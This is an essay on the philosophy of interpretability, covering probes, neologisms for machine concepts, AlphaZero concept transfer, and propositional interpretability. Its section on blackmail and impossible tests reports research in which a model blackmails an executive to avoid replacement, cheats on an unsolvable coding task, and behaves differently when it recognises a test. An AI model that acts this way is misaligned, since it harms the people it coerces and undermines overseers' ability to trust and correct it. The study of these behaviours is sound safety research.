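Differences between training runs are another reason for caution. Chughtai and colleagues distinguish strong universality, the claim that networks trained in similar ways learn the same features and circuits, from weak universality, the claim that they share only general principles. Their results supported the weak version. All the networks seemed to use the general matrix method, but which matrices they used, how many, and in what order they learned them varied with the random starting weights. Chughtai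 and colleagues conclude that interpreting one network isn't enough to understand the others, even on a task this narrow.

A network with one task also seldom has to separate incompatible ways of classifying things, whereas a language model has to handle chess notation, recipes and legal advice. *MetaOthello* (2026) comes closer to the language model's situation by training transformers on several versions of Othello with conflicting rules, so that the same moves can lead to different boards. "Mine" is then not enough to describe a square, because the disc's owner depends on which version is being played.

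A list of Othello moves doesn't label any piece "mine", so a probe that finds this distinction in Othello-GPT has found something the network computed. Probes of language models are harder to interpret because the property a researcher is looking for is often stated or implied in the text. Garg re-examined published probes that read a user's age, gender, education and social class from a chat model's activations with 94 to 98 per cent accuracy. A simple classifier given only the text of the conversations scored 92 to 98 per cent. The conversations were role-played and written to reveal these attributes, so the probes' accuracy can't show whether the model has any such categories of its own.

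## Machine concepts that people lack

A probe can find only a distinction that somebody has already thought of, such as which player's disc is on a square or how old a user is. A network may also depend on machine concepts, internal categories that may match no existing human concept. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) start from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently, and conclude that understanding AI will take neologisms, or new words.

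Hewitt and colleagues expect differences even where machine and human concepts seem to match. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a network, later known as the "sentiment neuron", whose activation tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would call what it tracks sentiment_M, with M for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out. They think familiar labels encourage confirmation bias, because researchers want to find human-like structure in networks. A new label can't remove this bias by itself, and researchers still have to find cases where the machine's category differs from the human one, as "mine" differs from "black" in Othello.

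A useful word also has the right amount of detail. A word for the exact positions of the chairs around one table would be too specific to be useful, and "thing" is too general to convey much. By this standard, a full list of activations is too detailed to explain a network, and a record of its inputs and outputs isn't detailed enough.

### Training a word while the model stays the same

A language model begins by looking up each token in a table, which gives the token's embedding, the vector that enters the first layer. Hewitt and colleagues added an entry for a new word, w, to the table of Gemma, a language model from Google. They put w in many prompts and paired each prompt with a preferred answer and a rejected one. Training then looked for the embedding e that minimises

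average of L(x, y⁺, y⁻)

where x is a prompt containing w, y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. L falls as the model becomes more likely to give the preferred answer. Nothing else in the model changes, so it treats prompts without w exactly as before. The training therefore doesn't give the model a new ability. It finds an input that triggers something the model could already do.

In the first experiment, the new word replaced "ensure" in requests such as "ensure that the response is between 600 and 1000 words". Gemma never met the length limits on the test questions with "ensure", but it met them much more often with the new word.

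The second experiment concerned variety. A stronger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, wrote several answers to each question, looking at its earlier answers each time. The preferred answer was the latest and the rejected one came just before it. Hewitt and colleagues then asked Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9. Someone who guesses at random finds the right number within n tries with probability

1 − (8/9)ⁿ

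which is 69 per cent after 10 guesses and over 99 per cent after 40. Gemma strongly favoured 5 and 7, so its chance was only about 20 per cent even after 100 guesses. With the new word its guesses varied much more, and it needed far fewer of them.

Length and variety are human concepts that the researchers wanted Gemma to respect, whereas the third experiment tried to capture Gemma's own idea of a good answer. Gemma answered each question several times and scored its answers, and the researchers used the highest-scoring answer as the preferred one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. Gemma's average score was 3.8 out of 5 when they asked for "extremely good_M" answers and 3.2 when they asked for "extremely not good_M" answers. When asked for an "extremely not good_M" tiramisu recipe, the model refused and warned about hazardous ingredients. This is consistent with its scoring, since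 it often gave refusals its lowest scores.

The difference of 0.6 is modest, though Gemma gives most answers a 4. The word also worked after "not", although its training included no such uses. But the researchers could have learned from Gemma's scores that it gives refusals lower marks. The experiment shows that a word can capture a model's preference before anyone has described it, but not that a person can acquire a concept she lacked this way.

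### "Give me a lack answer"

Once a model responds to a new word, one can ask it what the word means. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, did this with a later Gemma model and seven new words, each trained on 2,100 examples of some behaviour, such as flattery or wrong answers. The examples contained no definitions. To check Gemma's descriptions, the researchers put them into the prompt in place of the new word and measured how much of the behaviour came back:

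share recovered = (score with the description − usual score) ÷ (score of the training examples − usual score)

For example, Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the training examples for one word averaged 1.2. A description that brought Gemma's average down to 1.2 would score 100 per cent.

| Behaviour | New word | Longer description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
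| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the longer descriptions after reading Gemma's replies to a questionnaire, and it may have drawn on patterns in those replies as well as their stated content. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened with the word for using "like". A good description therefore doesn't always show that Gemma could define the word.

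In an informal experiment, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that produces one-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median answer from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that seems unrelated to a human reader but has a similar effect on models. Google made both models, so the association may come from something shared in their training.

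Other synonyms may be artefacts of the method. The embedding for short answers started as a copy of the one for "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. Asking for a "precise" answer did recover 48 per cent of the effect, but the list probably reflects the starting point as well as what the embedding learned.

One of the paper's concepts is close to a machine concept. The researchers trained a word for answers that Gemini would rate as more probable than a reference answer. People can define this property but can't easily see which answers have it. With the new word, Gemma produced such answers 67 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent when the prompt contained a few examples instead.

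In these experiments, the model could read the new words but not write them. This limits the comparison with human vocabulary, because we usually tell whether someone has understood a word by how she uses it. Wittgenstein's pupil had to write out the series before his teacher could see that he had understood "add 2" differently.

### Extracting concepts from AlphaZero

Chess offers a better test of whether people can learn a concept from a machine. DeepMind's program AlphaZero became stronger than any human player by playing against itself, without seeing human games. It combines a network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked in AlphaZero for concepts behind plans that last several moves.

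They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that one can teach to another player or network to help it solve a task. They also assume that each concept corresponds to a direction v in the network's activations. In any position, AlphaZero's search compares its preferred line of play with worse ones. If it prefers a line because the line increases some concept, v should match the activations along that line better than the activations along the others. The researchers therefore looked for the v that minimises

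|v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|

subject to v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ at every step t

where zₜ⁺ holds the activations t moves into the preferred line and zₜ⁻ those t moves into a worse one. The sum keeps most entries of v at zero. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality points the other way. (As written, a vector of zeros meets every condition, so a working version also needs a minimum margin.)

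*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, tests how well the method finds concepts that people had already labelled. In the layer the researchers later used for most of their work, the conditions held on new positions 99 per cent of the time for the presence of particular pieces, 92 per cent for strategic themes and 76 per cent for concepts from Stockfish, another chess program. Pushing the activations along the direction for a strategic theme could also help AlphaZero solve more puzzles on that theme, so at least some of these directions affect its play.

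To find concepts that people might lack, the researchers used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher, which means an expected score of about 61 per cent against the weaker one under the standard rating formula. They then kept only concepts that could be taught, which removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of a concept's positions. The researchers trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. Students who studied a concept's positions improved more than those who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games.

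The concepts also had to be new. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games through the network, and as many from grandmasters' games. In one late layer, the activations from AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 independent directions and those from human games 7,857. For each concept, the researchers measured how well they could rebuild v from k of the directions found in each set of games:

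novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

They kept a concept only if this was positive for every k they tried, which removed another 27.1 per cent. This tests what appears in human games, not what people understand. A grandmaster might know an idea well but avoid it as too risky against a human opponent.

### Four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the study. Each attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, saw AlphaZero's best lines for those puzzles, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. The players never saw labels for the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

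| Player | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two. (The paper gives player 4's improvement as 6 percentage points, which fits a score of 7 out of 16 better than 7 out of 15.)

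Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But with eight gains and two losses, the usual formula gives at least 0.3, so the improvement is less certain than reported. They themselves call the study a proof of concept.

One player went from none out of four to two out of four on a concept that combines piece placement with exploiting the opponent's weaknesses. In one of the practice puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, where it provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to e3. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king, so the detour is useful even though it looks pointless. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not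 advanced. In another puzzle, AlphaZero prepared to push a pawn in front of its own king, a plan the grandmaster called "not natural".

The 2023 version also describes a concept that a grandmaster apparently failed to learn. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles but rejected its pawn advance in a later one, because Black seemed able to keep an extra pawn or piece. AlphaZero gave more weight to gaining space.

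### Did the players learn a concept or only better moves?

The lesson may have helped the grandmasters only by encouraging them to look for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the improvement, but they argue that players at this level already search for such moves. They compared their artificial students with others that studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, but they report no such comparison for the grandmasters. A grandmaster who studied AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions might have improved just as much.

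Having a concept also includes knowing where it doesn't apply. Someone who had learned only that AlphaZero often plays odd moves would play them in positions where an ordinary move is better. The grandmasters' test couldn't reveal this mistake, because every puzzle was an example of one of the concepts. A better test would mix these puzzles with similar-looking positions where the concept gives the wrong answer, and ask the players to tell them apart.

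The scores may also underestimate what the players learned. Schut and colleagues noticed that in the final round the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another, so they could recognize the idea even when they did not trust it.

Nobody has put the concepts into words very well. Schut and colleagues describe one as roughly manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and admit that what some of the puzzles have in common isn't obvious. There may still have been something to learn, since Winch held that someone can follow a rule without being able to state it. But a player's idea and AlphaZero's might agree on a few puzzles and differ elsewhere, as the pupil's rule and the teacher's agreed up to 1000 and differed after it.

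The researchers suspect that AlphaZero often combines familiar ideas in ways that people tend to avoid because of their opening principles and reluctance to give up material. If so, the players may have learned when familiar concepts matter, which is valuable but different from learning a new one. The study is reasonable evidence that experts can learn something from AlphaZero's examples and use it in new positions, but much weaker evidence that they learned the concept encoded by v.

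### Alien concepts

Some machine concepts might be impossible for people to learn. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi call these alien concepts. If C_M is the set of concepts a machine can understand and C_H the set people can understand now, the alien concepts C_A lie within the difference:

C_A ⊂ C_M \ C_H

People could learn some of the machine concepts they lack with effort, good explanations or a suitable translation. The rest are alien concepts, which affect the machine's computation but remain incomprehensible to people whatever help they get.

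Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" in two versions. In the strong version, people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence within some "explanatory complexity class". In the weak version, they can understand most of its important behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw an analogy with computation: any universal computer can simulate any other with enough time and memory, and people with enough time, notes and tools might understand any mind of a certain kind. They offer no argument that either version is true, and they invite others to make the claims precise and prove or refute them.

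They do argue that interpretability depends on the weak version. If most of what matters in a network is incomprehensible, researchers can't explain the network to anyone, and people may come to live in a world built on knowledge that no human has. But the principle isn't yet precise enough to test. Nobody has defined the complexity class, and if it just meant the systems that people can understand, the principle would be true by definition. "Most" is also hard to measure. An explanation that covers 99 per cent of a model's behaviour might miss the rare cases that matter most for safety.

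The comparison with computers also has a weakness. A person with enough paper could simulate a language model by carrying out every multiplication, but could do so without understanding the model. An argument for explanatory optimism has to show both that people could follow the steps and that good explanations exist.

We can't infer from the chess study how common alien concepts are. If the grandmasters did learn AlphaZero's concepts, those concepts weren't alien, but the researchers had tested the grandmasters only on concepts they could teach to another network. The 97.6 per cent they discarded aren't necessarily alien either, since some were probably familiar ideas or applied to only one position.

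### Are new words necessary?

An alternative view is that the gap will close by itself as larger models trained on more data come to share people's concepts. Language models have already gone from barely producing a coherent paragraph to writing poems and computer programs. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) provides some support. It found that many human chess concepts can be read from the network's activations, although nobody trained it to play like a human. The game itself seems to make certain distinctions useful to any player.

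In the position paper on neologisms, Hewitt and colleagues reply that models still react to changes that mean nothing to people, such as a nonsense word in a prompt that makes a model ignore its safety training. They also expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as machines overtake people. That doesn't necessarily follow, because a machine can overtake people without having any new concepts. Schut and colleagues point out that a chess program may win through computing power, or by reasoning in new ways with knowledge people already have. AlphaZero may therefore share most of our chess concepts and still have some that we lack.

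Another objection is that existing words are enough because one can always write a longer description. Hewitt and colleagues accept that such a description may exist for any concept, but say it would be too clumsy to use. Without the word "house", people would have to explain what they meant every time, and they couldn't form words like "houseboat". This argument shows that new words are convenient, but it doesn't support the claim in the paper's title that existing vocabulary can't give understanding. In the follow-up experiments, ordinary descriptions recovered 83 per cent of the behaviour on average, nearly as much as the new words. However, the researchers had chosen those behaviours because they could describe them. A harder test would be to describe one of AlphaZero's concepts well enough for a grandmaster to use it without seeing any puzzles.

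Other researchers would prefer a complete map of a network's features and circuits, with as little abstraction as possible. Hewitt and colleagues doubt that anyone could produce such a map for a very large model. They also point to the roundworm *C. elegans*, whose nervous system biologists have fully mapped without learning how it produces the worm's behaviour. As with the simulated microprocessor, the map would not show which groupings of the network's parts matter. It could still help people find machine concepts, because it would show where a supposed concept enters the computation.

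### Models as teachers

The grandmasters couldn't ask AlphaZero any questions. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models should use conversation to help people understand how the models work. In agentic interpretability, as the paper calls this, the model keeps track of what a user knows and where she is confused, and offers explanations without waiting for the right question. Over time, the user should understand the model better.

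Kim and colleagues borrow an idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who thought people learn best from tasks that they can't yet do alone but can do with help. They imagine a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play, and then choose puzzles to teach a new concept called "super_chess_37". They report no experiment with such a tutor.

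The method depends on the model's cooperation. In mid-2025, Kim and colleagues thought that most advanced models didn't consistently show severe, overt deception, and saw this as a good time to learn from them. They recommend inspecting a model's internals directly when the stakes are high or the model may be deceptive. They also suggest changing a model's activations while asking it to explain what is happening, much as neurosurgeons talk to patients during brain surgery. A deceptive model would then have to keep its story consistent with what the researchers could see.

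It would be hard to tell whether such teaching worked, because each conversation depends on the person as much as the model. A patient tutor that adapts to its student can also leave her feeling that she understands when she doesn't. As Abel objected to Weber, the feeling of having understood someone isn't evidence that the explanation is right. One could test the student's understanding by asking her to predict what the model will do in new cases and comparing her predictions with those of someone who had only read its past answers.

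### Is this like learning another people's concepts?

Hewitt and colleagues compare neologisms to words that are hard to translate, such as the Dutch *gezelligheid*, a cosy sociability, and the Korean *jeong*, an affection that grows only through shared experience. An anthropologist in the Netherlands would learn *gezelligheid* by noticing which evenings people call *gezellig* and which they don't. The grandmasters also learned from examples, and like the anthropologist, they had to stop sorting cases in their usual way.

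The anthropologist can try out the word herself, though, and Dutch people will correct her. AlphaZero can show a player that a move is bad, but not that she has misunderstood the concept. Researchers could supply part of this correction by checking whether the concept's vector is active in positions that the player offers as examples. No anthropologist can check an interpretation this way, and doing so might help with what W. V. Quine called the indeterminacy of translation, the problem of choosing between interpretations that fit everything the informants say.

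The anthropologist also shares a great deal with the people she studies before she learns their language, because they all eat, tire and quarrel. Grandmasters and AlphaZero share the rules of chess and the aim of winning, which may be why the grandmasters could learn anything from a few examples. But AlphaZero never tires or takes advantage of a nervous opponent. It is less clear what people share with a language model, since the model learned from human writing but doesn't live the lives people were writing about.

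The comparison fails most clearly in that a participants' concept helps make an act the kind of act it is, while a machine concept of this kind helps cause the act. An anthropologist who doesn't know what barter is can't say what people are doing when they barter. A grandmaster who lacks AlphaZero's concept can still say that White moved a bishop to g5, because the rules of chess make it that move, but she doesn't know why the move is good. If researchers found an unfamiliar category behind a language model's refusals, they might learn why it refuses some requests and not others, but they would still need the ordinary concept of refusal in order to say what they had explained.

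## Whether a model's beliefs and meanings can be read from its internals

An anthropologist can use a shared language to ask Dutch people what *gezelligheid* means. In *Word and Object* (1960), the American philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who shares no language with the people being studied. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit" as a first guess. The linguist then tests the guess by asking "gavagai?" in various situations and noting whether the speaker agrees.

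*What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (Demichelis, 2024) applies the "gavagai" example to neural networks. "Gavagai" might refer to the rabbit's ears, its whiskers or the animal in a particular position. An image classifier may likewise apply "wolf" to snow if every wolf in its training photos stood in snow. But further evidence can settle cases like these. The linguist can wait for a rabbit whose ears are hidden, and engineers can show the classifier a wolf on grass.

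Quine's own alternatives are harder to rule out. "Gavagai" might mean "undetached rabbit parts" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit", and both are present wherever a rabbit is. Pointing twice and asking whether this is the same gavagai as that one wouldn't settle the question, because the linguist also had to translate the local word for "same", which might mean "part of the same animal as". Quine concluded that conflicting translations could fit everything the speakers say and do, and that no further fact would make one of them correct. He called this the indeterminacy of translation.

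### Karl as a physical system

Radical interpretation means working out what an agent believes, wants and means with no prior knowledge of its language or mind. Donald Davidson introduced the term in 1973. His interpreter observes only behaviour, especially which sentences a speaker accepts as true and when. Suppose Kurt accepts "Es regnet" when it is raining nearby and rejects it when it is dry. The sentence probably means that it is raining, but it could mean that the sun is shining if Kurt is always wrong about the weather. Davidson's interpreter rules out such possibilities by assuming that speakers are right about most things, which is called the principle of charity.

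A language model's agreement is weaker evidence than Kurt's. Developers can train a model to agree with its users, and it may then accept a false sentence because the user seems to want agreement.

David Lewis gave his interpreter much more to work with. In a 1974 reply to Davidson, he imagined getting to know a man called Karl, and stated the problem as "Given P, the facts about Karl as a physical system, solve for the rest," where the rest is Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings. Lewis thought the interpreter would also need principles such as charity and the assumption that people mostly act sensibly given what they believe and want. If two interpretations satisfied every known principle perfectly, Lewis would have concluded that some principle was still missing, while Quine would have concluded that there was no further fact about which interpretation was correct.

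Lewis admitted that nobody will ever have all the physical facts about Karl. For a language model, developers have something close to the equivalent.

### A log of beliefs and goals

Chalmers adapts Lewis's problem to AI in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. The interpreter now starts with computational facts, such as a network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, along with relevant facts about its environment. The task is to work out the system's propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing that something is the case or wanting it to be.

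A list of active concepts isn't enough to show what a model believes. Features for killing and for humans might both be active whether the model is processing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even a complete proposition doesn't show the model's attitude toward it. If a bank's system represents that members of some group are often denied loans, it might believe this or have it as a goal.

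Chalmers therefore proposes a "thought log", in which another program would keep a running record of a system's attitudes. In his example, a chess program has the goal of winning. It judges, with 0.8 confidence, that moving its queen to f8 will win, so it adopts that move as a goal and makes it. A fuller log would also link each attitude to the ones that led to it and to the mechanism behind it.

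No log of a model's attitudes could be complete, because anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. Chalmers suggests recording only the most important attitudes or those active at the time. He expects to find active judgments in the model's activations and lasting beliefs, such as that Paris is the capital of France, in its weights.

To avoid disputes about whether AI systems have minds, he also allows for generalised attitudes that don't require one. A thermostat could then represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and have the goal that it be 70. This makes the project easier to start, but we learn less from an entry in such a log than from the same words about a person, since we wouldn't expect a thermostat to be surprised if the temperature turned out to be 50.

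### What existing methods could add to the log

Most theories of mental content are based on information, use or both. These are also the first two of Harding's conditions for representation. Chalmers thinks information works well for perception but less well for concepts such as addition or democracy. Use works better for abstract concepts but often doesn't determine a single content. Current methods provide some evidence about both information and use, but each method would leave gaps in the log.

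| Method | What it could record | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring or editing activations to locate a fact | Facts chosen in advance | Goals, and facts nobody thought to test |
| Probes for whole propositions | Who lives where, in a simple story | Goals, and cases where nobody knows the truth |
| Sparse autoencoders | An open-ended list of active features | How concepts combine, and which attitude they belong to |
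| The model's written reasoning | Whole sentences, including stated goals | Assurance that the sentences match the process |

Feng and colleagues developed the probes for whole propositions. Suppose a model reads that Greg lives in Italy and Anna lives in Peru. One probe finds the names and another finds the countries, but their outputs don't show who lives where. A third probe pairs Greg with Italy by comparing parts of the activation vectors that match when the model has linked two items. The method works only for the kinds of names and relations that the researchers chose beforehand.

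An edited fact can look like a belief but fail when the prompt reverses it. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome may still not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". A feature that is active when a model flatters someone can also mislead, because it may correspond to flattering behaviour rather than to a concept of flattery, since people can flatter without having the concept.

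Goals are especially hard to find with probes. Researchers can label stories by whether the key is in the chest, but they have no independent record of a model's goals. Beliefs are also hard to identify when a model's answer to a question changes with the wording. Chalmers suggests that such a model makes different judgments at different times and has no settled belief. He compares this to people who are in between believing something and not believing it.

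### How researchers found "desperate"

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) came closer to finding something like an attitude in Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, they looked for internal representations of 171 emotion concepts, from "afraid" to "worthless".

They had the model write 12 stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion, about 205,000 stories in all. The instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through what the characters did, said and thought. The researchers ran the stories back through the model and calculated

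vₑ = average activations for emotion e − average activations for all the emotions

They then removed from each vector the main patterns of variation that also appeared in emotionally neutral dialogues.

To check that the vectors didn't just respond to emotional words, the researchers changed single numbers in prompts. In one prompt, a user says they feel great after taking Tylenol for pain and asks for help getting more. When the dose rose from 1,000 to a life-threatening 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active in later layers, even though the user still reported feeling great.

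The researchers also asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and used its choices to give each activity a chess-style rating. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Under the standard rating formula, an activity that gains 212 points would be chosen about 77 per cent of the time over one that was previously its equal.

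### Blackmail and impossible tests

In one test, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex reads that another AI system is about to replace it and that Kyle, the executive in charge, is having an affair. The researchers counted how often the model blackmailed Kyle. They used an early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5, because the final version recognised the scenario as a test so readily that it didn't blackmail anyone.

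In another test, the model has to write a program that adds up a list of numbers within an impossible time limit. It can pass by checking a few numbers, assuming the whole list is evenly spaced, and using a formula. That program would give wrong answers for unevenly spaced lists.

| Change to the activations | Blackmail | Cheating on the addition task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Add "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
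| Subtract "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Subtract "desperate" or add "calm" | 0% | 0% |

Each change was 5 per cent as large as a typical activation vector in that layer. Across seven impossible programming tasks, the model cheated about 5 per cent of the time when the researchers strongly subtracted "desperate" and about 70 per cent of the time when they strongly added it.

Adding either the "happy" or the "sad" vector reduced blackmail, so the effect didn't depend simply on whether the emotion was positive or negative. Subtracting "nervous" increased blackmail, and the model then expressed few moral doubts. Adding a little anger also increased it, but adding a lot made the model reveal the affair to the whole company, so it no longer had anything to threaten Kyle with.

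When the researchers added "desperate" to the model's activations during the addition task, the model cheated without clearly showing desperation in its text. Davidson's interpreter, who sees only behaviour, would have missed what led to the cheating, but an interpreter who can see and change the activations could find it.

### Desperate about what?

Sofroniew and colleagues don't claim that the model feels anything, or that these representations work like human emotions. They also expect many other representations to contribute to blackmail and cheating. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) likewise treats their results as evidence of emotion concepts, not of complete artificial emotions.

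The vectors track whichever emotion matters for the text the model is about to produce, rather than a lasting mood, and the same vectors serve for the assistant, the user and characters in stories. The researchers trained another probe to detect emotions that a speaker has but may not express. It did much better than chance on dialogues similar to those it was trained on, but in ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content. The researchers think a lasting state might still exist in a form that their probes can't detect.

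*World Properties without World Models* (2026) questions some of the evidence that the vectors represent concepts and not just words. It repeats the method with static word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers based on which words tend to occur together. A story about a man who has lost his job and his wife and faces arrest contains many words that often appear near "desperate", even if it never uses that word. Averaged static vectors also identified the emotions in stories on new topics. The vectors for the emotion words alone accounted for most of this accuracy, though vectors made from whole stories were 6 to 28 percentage points more accurate. Because Anthropic hasn't released its stories, this tests the method and not Claude itself. The objection is also weaker against the Tylenol result, where the words stayed the same, and it doesn't explain the effects on blackmail and cheating.

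An entry of "desperate" in Chalmers's log would leave out who is desperate and about what. In the blackmail test, the "desperate" vector becomes active when the model reads Kyle's plea to keep his affair secret, and again when the model reasons about its own situation. The model represents the current speaker's emotion separately from the other speaker's, so the log might be able to record whose emotion it is. But the vectors don't show what the emotion is about, so someone would have to work that out from the rest of the activations or from the text.

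The name "desperate" is also a translation, as "rabbit" was. The "desperate" vector makes the model more likely to produce "urgent" and "bankrupt" as well as "desperate", so a critic could call it "urgency" instead. Researchers could test this by giving the model a passage about a calm surgeon who has to work fast. If the vector stayed inactive, "urgency" would be the wrong name.

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, argues that refusing to use psychological words for models is also risky, because people may miss important behaviour. The experiments give this some support. Anyone who knows how desperate people behave could have guessed that calm would reduce cheating, and the interventions confirmed it. Weber similarly required an explanation both to make sense and to have causal support. But he wanted the explanation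 to give the act's meaning for the agent, and the study leaves open whether anything has a meaning for the model.

### Wittgenstein's seeds

Ludwig Wittgenstein questioned whether thoughts must have any orderly counterpart inside a person. In §608 of the posthumous collection *Zettel*, he accepts that nerve impulses may correspond to the words someone speaks or writes, but he asks why this order should continue further into the brain and suggests that it might arise out of chaos. He imagines seeds that always grow into the kind of plant they came from, although nothing in a seed corresponds to that plant, so one could tell what would grow only by knowing where the seed came from.

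Anyone who copies a model's weights gets the same probabilities from the copy without knowing how the model was trained, so language models aren't like these seeds. Researchers can look for orderly representations inside a network, and they have found some in work on Othello and on emotion vectors. These findings don't show that every belief we might attribute to a model has its own internal counterpart.

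Wittgenstein's remarks on rules support a stronger objection that applies even to a perfectly orderly network. Suppose a model stops carrying in sums of more than twelve digits. As with the pupil told to add two, the mechanism behind the answers wouldn't show whether the model was adding badly or correctly following a different rule. The long answers are mistakes only because people share a practice of adding.

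Drawing on Wittgenstein, Demichelis argues that if only our language games, and no hidden rule, govern how we apply words, we can expect only partial interpretations of neural networks. He is right that nobody can know what a single number means, such as 0.42 at neuron 456, but a direction made up of many activations may still have a meaning that researchers can test. He is more convincing when he says that checking whether someone has understood an explanation requires talking to them, though an explanation that satisfies everyone can still make false predictions.

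### Who answers for a model's words?

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, develops the objection into an account of conversations with language models. Fenoglio argues that only people enforce standards of correctness and are accountable in these conversations, and that what a model's output counts as depends entirely on what people do with it. The argument draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom, for whom making a claim means taking on a commitment that others can challenge. To have the standing to make claims, a speaker must be open to challenge and sanction, and must bear the consequences when others stop accepting its claims. On this account, no test of a model's abilities or measurement of its activations could show that it has this standing.

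This is convincing for acts such as promising. If a model writes "I promise to pay you back", nobody can collect the money from it. It is less convincing for the content of ordinary words. A two-year-old who says "dog" can mean dogs before anyone holds her responsible for her claims. Fenoglio could reply that adults already correct her and are bringing her into the practice. But people also correct language models, both in training and in conversation, so Fenoglio would need to explain why only correcting the child counts.

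Fenoglio also leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems this standing. If they could, the obstacle is the position of models in our practices, which could change without any change to their weights.

### If meaning is use, don't models have it?

Wittgenstein's emphasis on use also supports the opposite conclusion. He imagined that everyone has a box containing something they call a "beetle", and nobody can look into anyone else's. People could use the word in the same way even if the contents differed or some boxes were empty. Language models explain, translate and joke with words like "rabbit", so if understanding a word is a matter of using it correctly, we can't deny that they understand it just because they may lack some private experience.

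But for Wittgenstein, use includes the activities around the words. In one of his examples, a builder calls out "slab" and his assistant brings one. A model that only writes text takes part in very few such activities, while one that sends emails and runs programs takes part in more, so the argument depends partly on what people connect the model to. If use settles what a word means, activations are mainly evidence of how the model would use the word in cases nobody has tried.

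Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, give internal mechanisms a larger role. They regard understanding as a grasp of connections and distinguish three levels of it:

- **Conceptual understanding:** the model connects different descriptions of the same thing.
- **Understanding of the state of the world:** it connects concepts into facts and keeps track of changes.
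- **Principled understanding:** it replaces many memorised facts with a compact rule, as the networks that learned to add on a circle did.

Their main example of the first level is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. It responds to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions in many languages, and it reaches its highest activation only when the bridge is in the input. When researchers fixed the feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model output statements that it was the bridge.

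A model may use such mechanisms for one task and crude shortcuts for another, so Beckmann and Queloz don't think there is a single answer to whether it understands. Judging each task separately seems more useful than a yes or no, since people can then tell which of the model's answers are likely to hold up in unfamiliar cases.

Philosophers also discuss the demand that a concept must have correct and incorrect uses. Some think it is enough that other people can assess the use. Others think a state can have a function because of its history, as a heart has the function of pumping blood because natural selection favoured hearts that did so. On that view, training gave the bridge feature its function, and the feature makes an error if it responds to a different bridge as though it were the one it represents.

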